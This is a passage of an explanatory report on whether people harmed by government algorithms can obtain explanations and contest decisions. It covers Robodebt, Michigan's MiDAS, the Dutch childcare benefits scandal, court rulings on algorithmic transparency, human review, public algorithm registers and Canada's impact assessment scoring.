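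She would still face a demanding test, because courts let the authority decide how much to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because officials who depend on a system need information about its reliability to make a rational decision.

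Even if the courts accept Huq's argument, the duty is only to inquire, so a department could satisfy it by testing its tool thoroughly and never mention the tool to claimants. The argument would be most useful to someone who already has a case in court, where the department must be candid about how it reached its decision.

### Reasons: the Italian teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, relied on the older duty to give reasons. In a national recruitment drive, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Some got posts in distant provinces although places they had preferred had vacancies, and nobody could tell them why.

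In April 2019 the court upheld the teachers' challenge. It welcomed the use of software for large, routine procedures, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, still subject to the ordinary principles of administrative law. People must be able to know who designed the rule, how they developed it, what data it uses and what it prioritizes. The ministry must also state the legal rule behind the formula, and a judge must be able to review the result.

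In a second judgment that December, the court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, and that it must not discriminate. It also rejected software companies' confidentiality claims, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency obligations that come with it. Italy's 2023 public procurement code adopted the court's main principles, so agencies must now consider them when they buy software.

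Translating the algorithm into a legal rule comes closer to giving a refused applicant what they need than listing factors and weights. A teacher, for example, could compare the translated rule with the law and argue that the ministry had put the priorities in the wrong order. This works well because officials had chosen the priorities. If a model learned from past cases that people who move often are riskier, the agency may have no legal rule to translate that pattern into.

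### Code: Spain's energy subsidy

Spain's BOSCO program determines whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was denying the discount to eligible people, and asked the government for the source code in 2018. The government refused, and so did the transparency authority and two courts, mainly to protect intellectual property and security.

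In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. It held that the state's intellectual property doesn't automatically outweigh the public's right to information, and that the security risk didn't justify a complete refusal. It stressed that citizens must be able to check the programs the state uses to apply the law to them.

Civio relied on freedom of information law, so it didn't need to be a customer who had been refused or to show that software had decided alone. The code was also the right thing to ask for, because BOSCO applies fixed rules that a programmer can compare with the legal conditions line by line. The same ruling would achieve less with a machine-learning model, because outsiders would also need its weights and a description of its training data.

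### Secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so people challenging secret scores have relied on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer kept its method secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges about the tool's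 secrecy and limitations.

The Houston school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and aimed to dismiss most of those with poor ratings. The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge rejected some of its claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district couldn't check them either. In the settlement that followed, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

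Loomis had more to lose than the teachers but got less protection. The courts would mainly explain this by saying that his judge weighed other evidence, while Houston planned to dismiss teachers largely because of a score. European data protection law makes the same distinction, with the same weakness, since a judge may not know how strongly a score influenced her. Loomis could also check only the facts that went into his score, so he couldn't have found out if the formula gave one of them far too much weight.

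Neither the Houston case nor the Wisconsin case made a company reveal its formula. The Houston judge thought the right remedy for a violation would be to drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone, which seems sensible. A government can keep a supplier's method secret, but it can't then dismiss people because of the results. American lenders already face a stricter rule than the Wisconsin courts. They must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low.

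### Claimants without experts

In all of these cases, people needed persistence or money to seek information. Civio waited seven years for the BOSCO code. CK, whose case concerned a phone contract worth €120 a year, had a final judgment in 2019 but was still arguing in 2025 about what the firm had to tell her. In Houston, the union's expert saw far more of the formula than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

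Ana is unlikely to do any of this. Without a lawyer, she can expect a letter with reasons for the refusal and a general privacy notice. She may also get a short explanation if she knows to ask for one and the agency accepts that she is entitled to it, but that explanation might well be accurate and still not help her.

Her most useful right may be the much older and simpler right to ask for a copy of her personal data. Anyone covered by the GDPR can do this free of charge, whether or not software made a decision alone. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that this right lets people check whether their data are correct, and that it extends to a profile an organisation has generated about them. The agency may withhold the score if national law protects fraud checks, but it would struggle much more to justify withholding her address history. If the register counted one of her moves twice, she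 could see the mistake there without understanding the model.

That helps only with mistakes in a person's own records. If the threshold is too low, or the model marks down everyone who rents, Ana's file can be entirely correct, leaving her no error to point to. A group with lawyers and experts can find such faults, and when it wins a case, people who have never heard of it also benefit. The end of SyRI protected everyone in the neighbourhoods it had targeted, including those who never knew the government was scoring them.

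## Can affected people contest a decision in practice?

Contestation means challenging a decision or a tool before someone who has the power to change it. The letter refusing Ana's claim gives her a deadline for an appeal, so she has a formal way to challenge the decision. In practice, she has to find out what happened, understand the reason, get evidence that it is wrong, reach a reviewer who can change the decision, and manage without the money until the reviewer decides. If 70% of the claimants who reached each step got through it, only about 17% would get through all five. If the tool is at fault, a successful appeal by Ana won't help other claimants unless the agency corrects their cases too.

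### Finding out in time

For nearly two years, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud, without any official looking at their cases. The system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to people whose records didn't match. Many of them had stopped claiming long before, and the agency put the questionnaire in online accounts they no longer opened. If people didn't reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

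Many people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 85% of them, about 34,000, were wrong. A short phone call might have prevented nearly all of these errors.

Someone who gets a letter on time may still not know that a tool selected her. The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model on childcare benefits in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about it. A parent who doesn't know about the model can't argue that it discriminated against her, though she can still dispute a missing receipt.

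### Reasons that applicants can't use

Canada has published a good deal about the tool that sorts temporary visa applications. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the immigration department's official disclosures (an impact assessment and a technical review) with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The disclosures describe a decision tree, a readable type of model, that sorts applications by complexity. It can approve someone's eligibility, but officers make every refusal, and they see neither the sorting rules nor the tool's analysis. The technical reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear".

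The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums on immigration to Canada, written between June 2021 and September 2025. A program grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers closely read the three groups about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. Applicants in these groups rarely mentioned the algorithm. They wanted to know how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether a family should apply together.

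In one post, a man who had applied for a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours in Canada reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. Other users typically answered such questions with advice from their own cases, such as proving that you own property or attaching a letter from your employer.

Applicants also compared waiting times because they didn't trust the official estimate. One user saw the estimate rise from about 210 days to more than 390, while another had just received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once wanted them with her for the birth, and asked whether to apply again now or wait a year. In its assessment, the department rates the tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

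Das and colleagues conclude that the disclosures make the tool understandable to auditors but leave applicants to guess. They also warn that guessing can lead people to misrepresent their circumstances, which creates more work for officers and makes later applicants wait longer.

The posts are good evidence that these applicants weren't given reasons they could use. They are much weaker evidence about the tool, because an officer wrote each refusal and nobody on the forum could tell whether the tool had caused a delay. People who got a visa quickly also have less reason to post. The man with the four-hour stopover needed the officer to say how much money would have been enough, and a longer document about the decision tree wouldn't have told him.

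### Evidence inside the tool

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses, who had previously used their own judgement to recommend the hours, now entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the program assigned each person to a care level. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

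Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours had fallen. The lawsuit let its lawyers demand documents and question the people behind the system under oath. They learned that a software company had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong result, and that a version of the program did not account for problems caused by diabetes.

Dobbs could not have found the coding mistake by checking her own file, because the mistake was in the program. An ordinary appeal might have won her more hours, but it would probably have left the mistake in place for everyone else. The lawsuit exposed the errors, but the plaintiffs won because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting the rule, which a state judge struck down in 2018.

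### How Robodebt invented a debt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, welfare recipients had to find the evidence. The government averaged a person's income from tax records and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose Leo works casually in a café. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and he loses 50 cents of it for every dollar he earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Over the year he earns $20,800, an average of $800 a fortnight:

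| Leo's work | Fortnights | Actual pay, per fortnight | Correct benefit, per fortnight | Benefit if he had earned the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy season | 8 | $2,000 | $0 | He claimed nothing |
| A few shifts | 6 | $800 | $250 | $250 |
| No work | 12 | $0 | $600 | $250 |

Leo reported all his income and received the right amount, so he owes nothing. But by averaging his income, the agency would count $800 of earnings in each of the 12 fortnights when he had no work. He would appear to have been overpaid by $350 each time, and the agency would calculate a debt of $4,200.

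Irregular pay like Leo's is common among people who move in and out of benefits. An Austaxpolicy article, based on a report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, adds that students are especially exposed because the Australian tax year doesn't match the academic year. A student who finishes in November and starts a job in December has seven months of wages by the end of the tax year in June. Averaging then assigns some of those wages to the months when she was studying.

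The agency then asked the person to explain the difference. Normally, someone who claims that you owe them money has to prove it. Under Robodebt, a person who failed to explain the difference owed the debt, as *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving compensation, records. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so Leo might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years before. The department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers, but the scheme largely left recipients to get them.

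Some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help. It did so inconsistently, and the markers identifying them on file often lapsed, so the scheme was hardest on those least able to respond.

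Beach puts the total at $1.763 billion or more in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each.

### Judges who thought they had no choice

Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud could go to court, but for years the courts mostly upheld the decisions against them.

The tax authority's risk model learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. One input was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. If the model selected a family, the authority suspended its benefits and an official investigated. The official couldn't see what had produced the score. Parents who asked what evidence was missing often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, which Amnesty International calls a perverse incentive.

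The repayment rule caused much of the financial damage. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000 and the parents must pay €1,000. If the parents paid only €600, or paid it all but could prove only €600, the tax authority would demand back the whole €9,000 rather than the €400 shortfall.

The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law left the tax authority no choice: parents who couldn't show that they had paid their full share had no right to any of the benefit. A judge could therefore check whether €400 was missing, but not whether it was fair to demand €9,000 because of it. Lower courts generally followed this reading. In October 2019, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law, the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce the repayment and had to consider whether it was proportionate.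 The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Knowing about the risk model would have been of limited help to these parents. They could have challenged the use of nationality, and the authority might have had to drop it. But a parent with €400 missing would still have owed €9,000 under the courts' reading of the law, no matter how the authority had identified her. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

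### Can officials correct a tool?

Most people never reach a judge, so they depend on human review, in which an official checks the tool's output and can override it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such officials. He argues that officials mostly can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they often make the result worse when they override a tool.

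Green's more serious objection is that the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate. An agency that doubts its tool can add an official to review the decisions and keep using it. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, who may never have had a realistic chance to catch the error. Because even minimal review makes decisions seem fairer to the public, the agency also has good reason to choose the cheapest kind.

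In an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen (2019), members of the public predicted whether American defendants would get into trouble if released before trial. Even when shown a risk score, they predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score was. The participants were not trained officials, and their predictions did not affect anyone's release.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice any more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this effect, but it took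 place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the officials unusually careful.

There is also evidence from real work that officials catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with details of the allegation and the family's records.

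Human review may have reduced errors in Michigan, but many remained. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong, compared with 85% of those the software made alone. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement might not explain the whole difference. Even if it does, a 44% error rate is terrible for fraud findings.

Green is therefore right that an official's presence proves very little, but too pessimistic if he means that officials can never help. An official who opens Ana's bank statements can see that her income is under the limit whatever her score is, but not if the official has only the score and two minutes. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it, and then let the public review that evidence. An agency could get some of this evidence by adding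 files with known errors to officials' ordinary work and counting how many they correct.

### Paying while you wait

The Australian government could take Robodebts out of people's future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. Dutch parents had to repay immediately and in one sum. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

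Recovering a disputed debt before an appeal is over discourages people from appealing. If the agency takes $100 a fortnight from Leo's benefit and his appeal lasts a year, he will be $2,600 short by the time he wins. If the agency offers to settle the debt for smaller instalments, he may well accept, even though he owes nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency should generally not start or continue recovery while someone disputes a debt. Some people who owe money would then appeal just to delay paying, but a short delay seems acceptable when the government has so much more money than the people it is pursuing.

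Pausing recovery doesn't help Ana, because the agency has refused to pay her and so has nothing to recover. She would need a provisional payment or a much faster appeal. A provisional payment is riskier for the agency, which might not get the money back if she loses.

### Winning one case at a time

People who appealed against Robodebt at Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. In 431 cases, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the agency had used averaging, while in 114 it accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. That is a success rate of 79% on this point. (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's answer to parliament, gives the first figure as 424.)

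But these 545 decisions amount to only about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Others may have had their debts corrected earlier, by sending in payslips or asking for an internal review. Still, an agency that looked only at the number of appeals could easily have concluded that its tool was working well.

The high success rate should have warned the agency that something was wrong. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and did so again four times that year. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. Hearings at this level were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so the next person to appeal had no way of knowing about them. An appeal by the department would have taken the argument to a higher level of the tribunal and made it public.

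In September 2017 Carney learned that he would not be reappointed to the tribunal. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. In 2018 he published an article criticising the scheme, which helped prompt the social services department to ask outside lawyers for advice. The lawyers' draft advice was that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it.

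A person could also win without helping anyone else. In 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated it, found that she owed nothing and cancelled it. This left the court with little to decide and postponed a ruling that would have protected hundreds of thousands of people. That November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful.

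The Royal Commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish such decisions. Both changes would cost little. Publication is probably more important, because senior officials in the Robodebt years already had many warnings. If Carney's first ruling had been public, a legal aid lawyer could have shown it to every client with the same kind of debt.

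### Class actions

A class action lets one court case cover everyone with the same complaint, including people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Robodebt class action began in November 2019 and led to a settlement of about $112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Based on these documents, two group members sought to reopen the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

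The Federal Court approved a second settlement in June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to run the payment process and $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that helped pay for the litigation receives $35 million of the compensation. People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can generally choose a fixed $1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show the debt caused them loss. Anyone who wants more can submit evidence for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to someone's death, some of their close relatives can also claim.

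The settlement excludes people who answered a Robodebt letter with their own income records and then received a debt based on those records. Beach considers this fair because the agency never charged them an unlawful debt, though some of them objected that they had suffered too.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of the individual payments. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait 12 years for full compensation.

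People also had to register, and about 116,000 had done so by March 2026. SBS put the number at about 125,000 when the court approved the settlement. Even the higher figure is less than 30% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. One objector pointed out that many group members are vulnerable and wouldn't expect to have to register, because the first settlement hadn't required it. The government also gets back any leftover compensation, so it gains if eligible people don't register.

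Michigan argued that people couldn't sue the state for damages over a breach of its own constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument in July 2022, nearly seven years after the claimants filed the case. The state agreed to pay $20 million a few months later.

### Ombudsmen and automatic correction

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies free of charge. Unlike a court hearing one person's appeal, an ombudsman can investigate a whole scheme, often without waiting for a complaint. But ombudsmen usually can't order an agency to change a decision, and they depend on what the agency tells them. Beach notes the Royal Commission's finding that officials used deception to influence an ombudsman's report on Robodebt, which a minister then used to defend the scheme. A summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet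 lists the Ombudsman and the tribunal among the bodies that failed to hinder the scheme. The Commission wanted departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, which would at least make it riskier for officials to mislead the office.

The most effective remedy is for the agency to find everyone affected by the same fault and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. This is easier when the mistake was made by software, because the agency can search its records for every case with the same fault, such as every debt based on averaged income. When an official occasionally misreads the rules, nobody may know which cases she got wrong.

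In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund what people had paid towards debts based on income averaging, and cancel what they still owed. Most people didn't need to prove anything. The refunds reached far more people than the tribunal had, but they came about three years after Carney's first ruling, when a class action was already in progress.

Automatic correction works less well for the harm that follows a wrong decision. An agency can look up how much it took from Leo, but not whether he lost his flat as a result. The Dutch government offered affected parents a fixed €30,000, and Amnesty International criticised this kind of scheme because it ignores individual circumstances and discrimination. A fixed sum with the option of an individual assessment, as in the second Australian settlement, is a reasonable compromise if the fixed part comes quickly. It would be better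 still if the agency automatically paid that part to everyone whose records show they qualify.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts would have access to the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports on a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

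In *AI Consumer safety priorities* (2026), Rowland, Wells and four other ministers promise to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, but they don't describe its contents or give a date. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more specific bill in September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to notify people of automated decisions and explain them, make sure officials can override high-risk systems, and let the Ombudsman audit them. It would also preserve people's existing ways of seeking review. The bill was still before parliament when OPAX recorded this.

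Australia's employment department uses an automated system, the targeted compliance framework, to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. It began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of errors in the IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that these penalties would resume the following week. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training.

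Unlike the Robodebt tribunal rulings, the suspension protected everyone, including people who would never have appealed. But advocates say the government hasn't shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. The department could answer them by having independent reviewers check a random sample of new penalties before they take effect, and publishing how many were wrong.

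## Do public registers and impact assessments make agencies answerable?

Appeals and class actions usually begin after a tool has harmed people. Many governments now keep an algorithm register, a public list of the decision tools an authority uses, with standard information on each. Some require an impact assessment, a written study, normally done before a tool is used, of its likely effects on people. Both could expose a bad tool earlier. But they make an agency answerable only if someone can use the information to question the agency, and if the agency faces consequences for answering badly.

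### One entry: a search tool at the Canadian border

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, developer, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, and for the collections of personal records it uses.

One entry in the register covers Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. A fuzzy search finds near matches as well as exact ones, so it could connect "Mohamed Haddad" on a passport with "Mohammed Hadad" in a file. The tool searches several datasets, then scores and ranks the matches. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

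Suppose border officers question an innocent Mohamed Haddad for three hours every time he flies to Toronto. The entry would answer only some of his questions:

| His question | What the entry gives him |
|---|---|
| Does the agency use software to flag travellers? | Yes, with the tool's name and purpose |
| Which records does it search? | The 28 banks of personal information |
| Did it flag me? | Nothing |
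| How close must a match be before it counts? | Nothing |
| How often does it flag the wrong person? | Nothing |
| Can an officer ignore the flag? | Almost nothing |

The list of data banks is the most useful part of the entry for a person affected by the tool, because they can ask for the records the agency holds on them and might find someone else's details among them. But Das and colleagues could not tell from the entry whether a flag only advises the officer or triggers a mandatory check.

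About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees. Much of the register is office software, including chatbots, translation and legal research tools. But those employees include border officers, and travellers bear the consequences when officers act on a system's flag. The share of systems that use personal information, 21%, is probably a better rough guide to how many could affect individuals.

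Many entries omit basic facts. Nearly a quarter don't specify the data used, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output. Some openly describe a system as a pilot, while others promise speed and accuracy without mentioning that the system can make mistakes.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. The department may have listed it under another name, but that would be little help to an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news and searched for it.

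### How many tools are in the registers?

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022. By April 2026 it listed over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 that year.

It is hard to say how complete the register is. Open State (2024), a Dutch foundation that campaigns for open government, estimated in December 2024 that agencies had published only 2% of their algorithms with a significant impact. The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025. If all of them had a significant impact, the estimate implies nearly 34,000 such algorithms in total, and 1,600 entries would be less than 5% of that total. The estimate is very uncertain, but some agencies couldn't supply a better one. Amsterdam launched one of the world's first two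 city registers in 2020, yet its audit office later found that the city didn't have a clear picture of all the algorithms it used, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*.

Even prominent tools can be missing from public registers. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the Dutch benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency offers these parents a personal adviser to help them report changes in their income or household, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. This purpose is much kinder than that of the fraud model in the childcare benefits scandal, but the national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents would want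 to know this before accepting help, and they can't learn it from a register that doesn't list the tool. The finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën, had planned to register the agency's algorithms in 2026, so the agency still had a few weeks to do so on schedule.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model. It dates from 2021, but the government made it mandatory for central departments only in 2024. There were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* puts the total at 125 by April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, a later compilation, contains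 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The government met its end-of-2025 target for publishing records of all the in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments and any tools the departments had failed to identify. Bodies outside central government, such as local councils, can choose whether to take part. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also exempts information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

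### What agencies leave out

In October 2026 the Dutch government's audit service reported on 37 register entries from ten central government organisations. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the organisations nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but they listed almost only advantages in the field for weighing advantages against disadvantages. They left the impact assessment field empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders couldn't follow a third of the entries. The sample is small and includes no municipalities, but small towns with fewer specialists probably do no better.

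An empty impact assessment field in a register could mean that the agency never did an assessment, did one and kept it secret, or forgot to mention it. Agencies could resolve this by giving a one-sentence reason for each missing item. Entries can also go out of date, as Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check did when it kept claims from before the pilot.

Registers can also miss software from outside suppliers. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering it, and it wasn't always clear whether the developer or the user should do so. If 40 municipalities buy the same fraud model, each may assume the supplier should register it.

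What a register discloses also depends on its template. The Dutch standard has no separate field for training data (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). A standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, has required fields for the training data, how staff can intervene and how people can object, and an optional field for bias in the data. This would answer more of a claimant's questions, but cities don't have to use the standard.

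Germany has no federal register. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and used it to assess the country's two main public platforms on AI systems, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten and Plattform Lernende Systeme. The largest gaps were in information about training data and risk assessments. The test is somewhat harsh, because the platforms have different aims from the proposed register. Still, a German who wants a national overview has to use sites like these, where the same system sometimes appears under different names with different descriptions. In May 2026, about a third of the systems listed on the Marktplatz were not in operation.

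### Tools outside the EU database

The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, so the definition of AI partly determines what the public can find there. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that don't count as AI. A logistic regression multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The Commission also accepted that no list can settle every case.

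Suppose Ana's agency replaces its machine-learning model with a logistic regression that flags 93 of the 100 applicants the old model flagged. Almost nothing changes for applicants, but the agency might no longer have to register the tool. If so, following Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models would remove tools from the database. Canada's directive on automated decisions avoids this by covering both regression and fixed rules.

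Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. If the Canadian border tool were an EU high-risk system, Mr Haddad couldn't look it up. Secrecy may be justified for search terms or thresholds, which smugglers could use to avoid being flagged. But Canada published the tool's name, purpose and data banks, and those details probably wouldn't help a smuggler much.

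Authorities can also avoid controversy by choosing what to register. A 2022 study by Cath and Jansen, which Peljto and colleagues discuss, found that the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Residents therefore could not use those registers to learn about the tools most likely to harm them.

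### What registering does inside an agency

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from agencies that publish register entries and others from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. The authorities and watchdogs didn't find the registers useful, and agencies were selective about what they disclosed. Peljto and colleagues also report from her study that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

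But Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers could make agencies more disciplined. To fill in an entry, officials have to ask whether the tool is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage the risks. Someone in a benefits office might discover, for example, that nobody can name the law that allows the office to use address histories, and ask a lawyer. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". According to Digital Government, the Dutch market regulator also said that taking part in the national register prompted it to update and expand its internal list of algorithms.

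This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from what officials say about their own work. Officials who have spent weeks on an entry have reason to believe it was worthwhile, and governments will tend to feature an agency with a good story on their websites. The audit service's results suggest the effect is often weak. If filling in the form made officials weigh a tool's disadvantages, more entries would presumably mention some.

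A stronger test would compare similar tools before and after agencies register them, and count how often officials correct a data source, change a threshold or stop using the tool. It would also track whether the effect lasts, because staff may have a useful argument over their first entry but mostly copy text by their tenth.

### How Canada scores a tool's impact

Canada's directive requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk score and a mitigation score. The risk questions cover topics that include whether the people affected are vulnerable, what personal data the system uses and whether the agency could reverse a wrong decision. Answers that raise more concern add more points. The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consulting people, testing the data and letting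 people challenge the result.

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. But if the agency earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the questionnaire first reduces its risk score by 15%. The main duties rise with the level:

| Level | Risk score | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Software alone | None | None |
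| II | 26–50% | Software alone | At least one | None |
| III | 51–75% | An official | At least one | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | An official | At least two | Treasury Board |

Suppose a benefits tool scores 104 out of a possible 200 risk points, or 52%. This puts it in Level III, so an official must make the final decisions. If the agency reports enough safeguards, the score drops to about 88 points, or 44%, which moves the tool to Level II, where software can refuse people by itself.

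The fixed duties are a strength because an agency can't conclude that a tool is dangerous and then do nothing. However, the agency that wants the tool also fills in the questionnaire, which may help explain why the immigration department gave its visa-sorting tool a low rating. A safeguard can also earn points without working well, such as an appeal process that takes two years.

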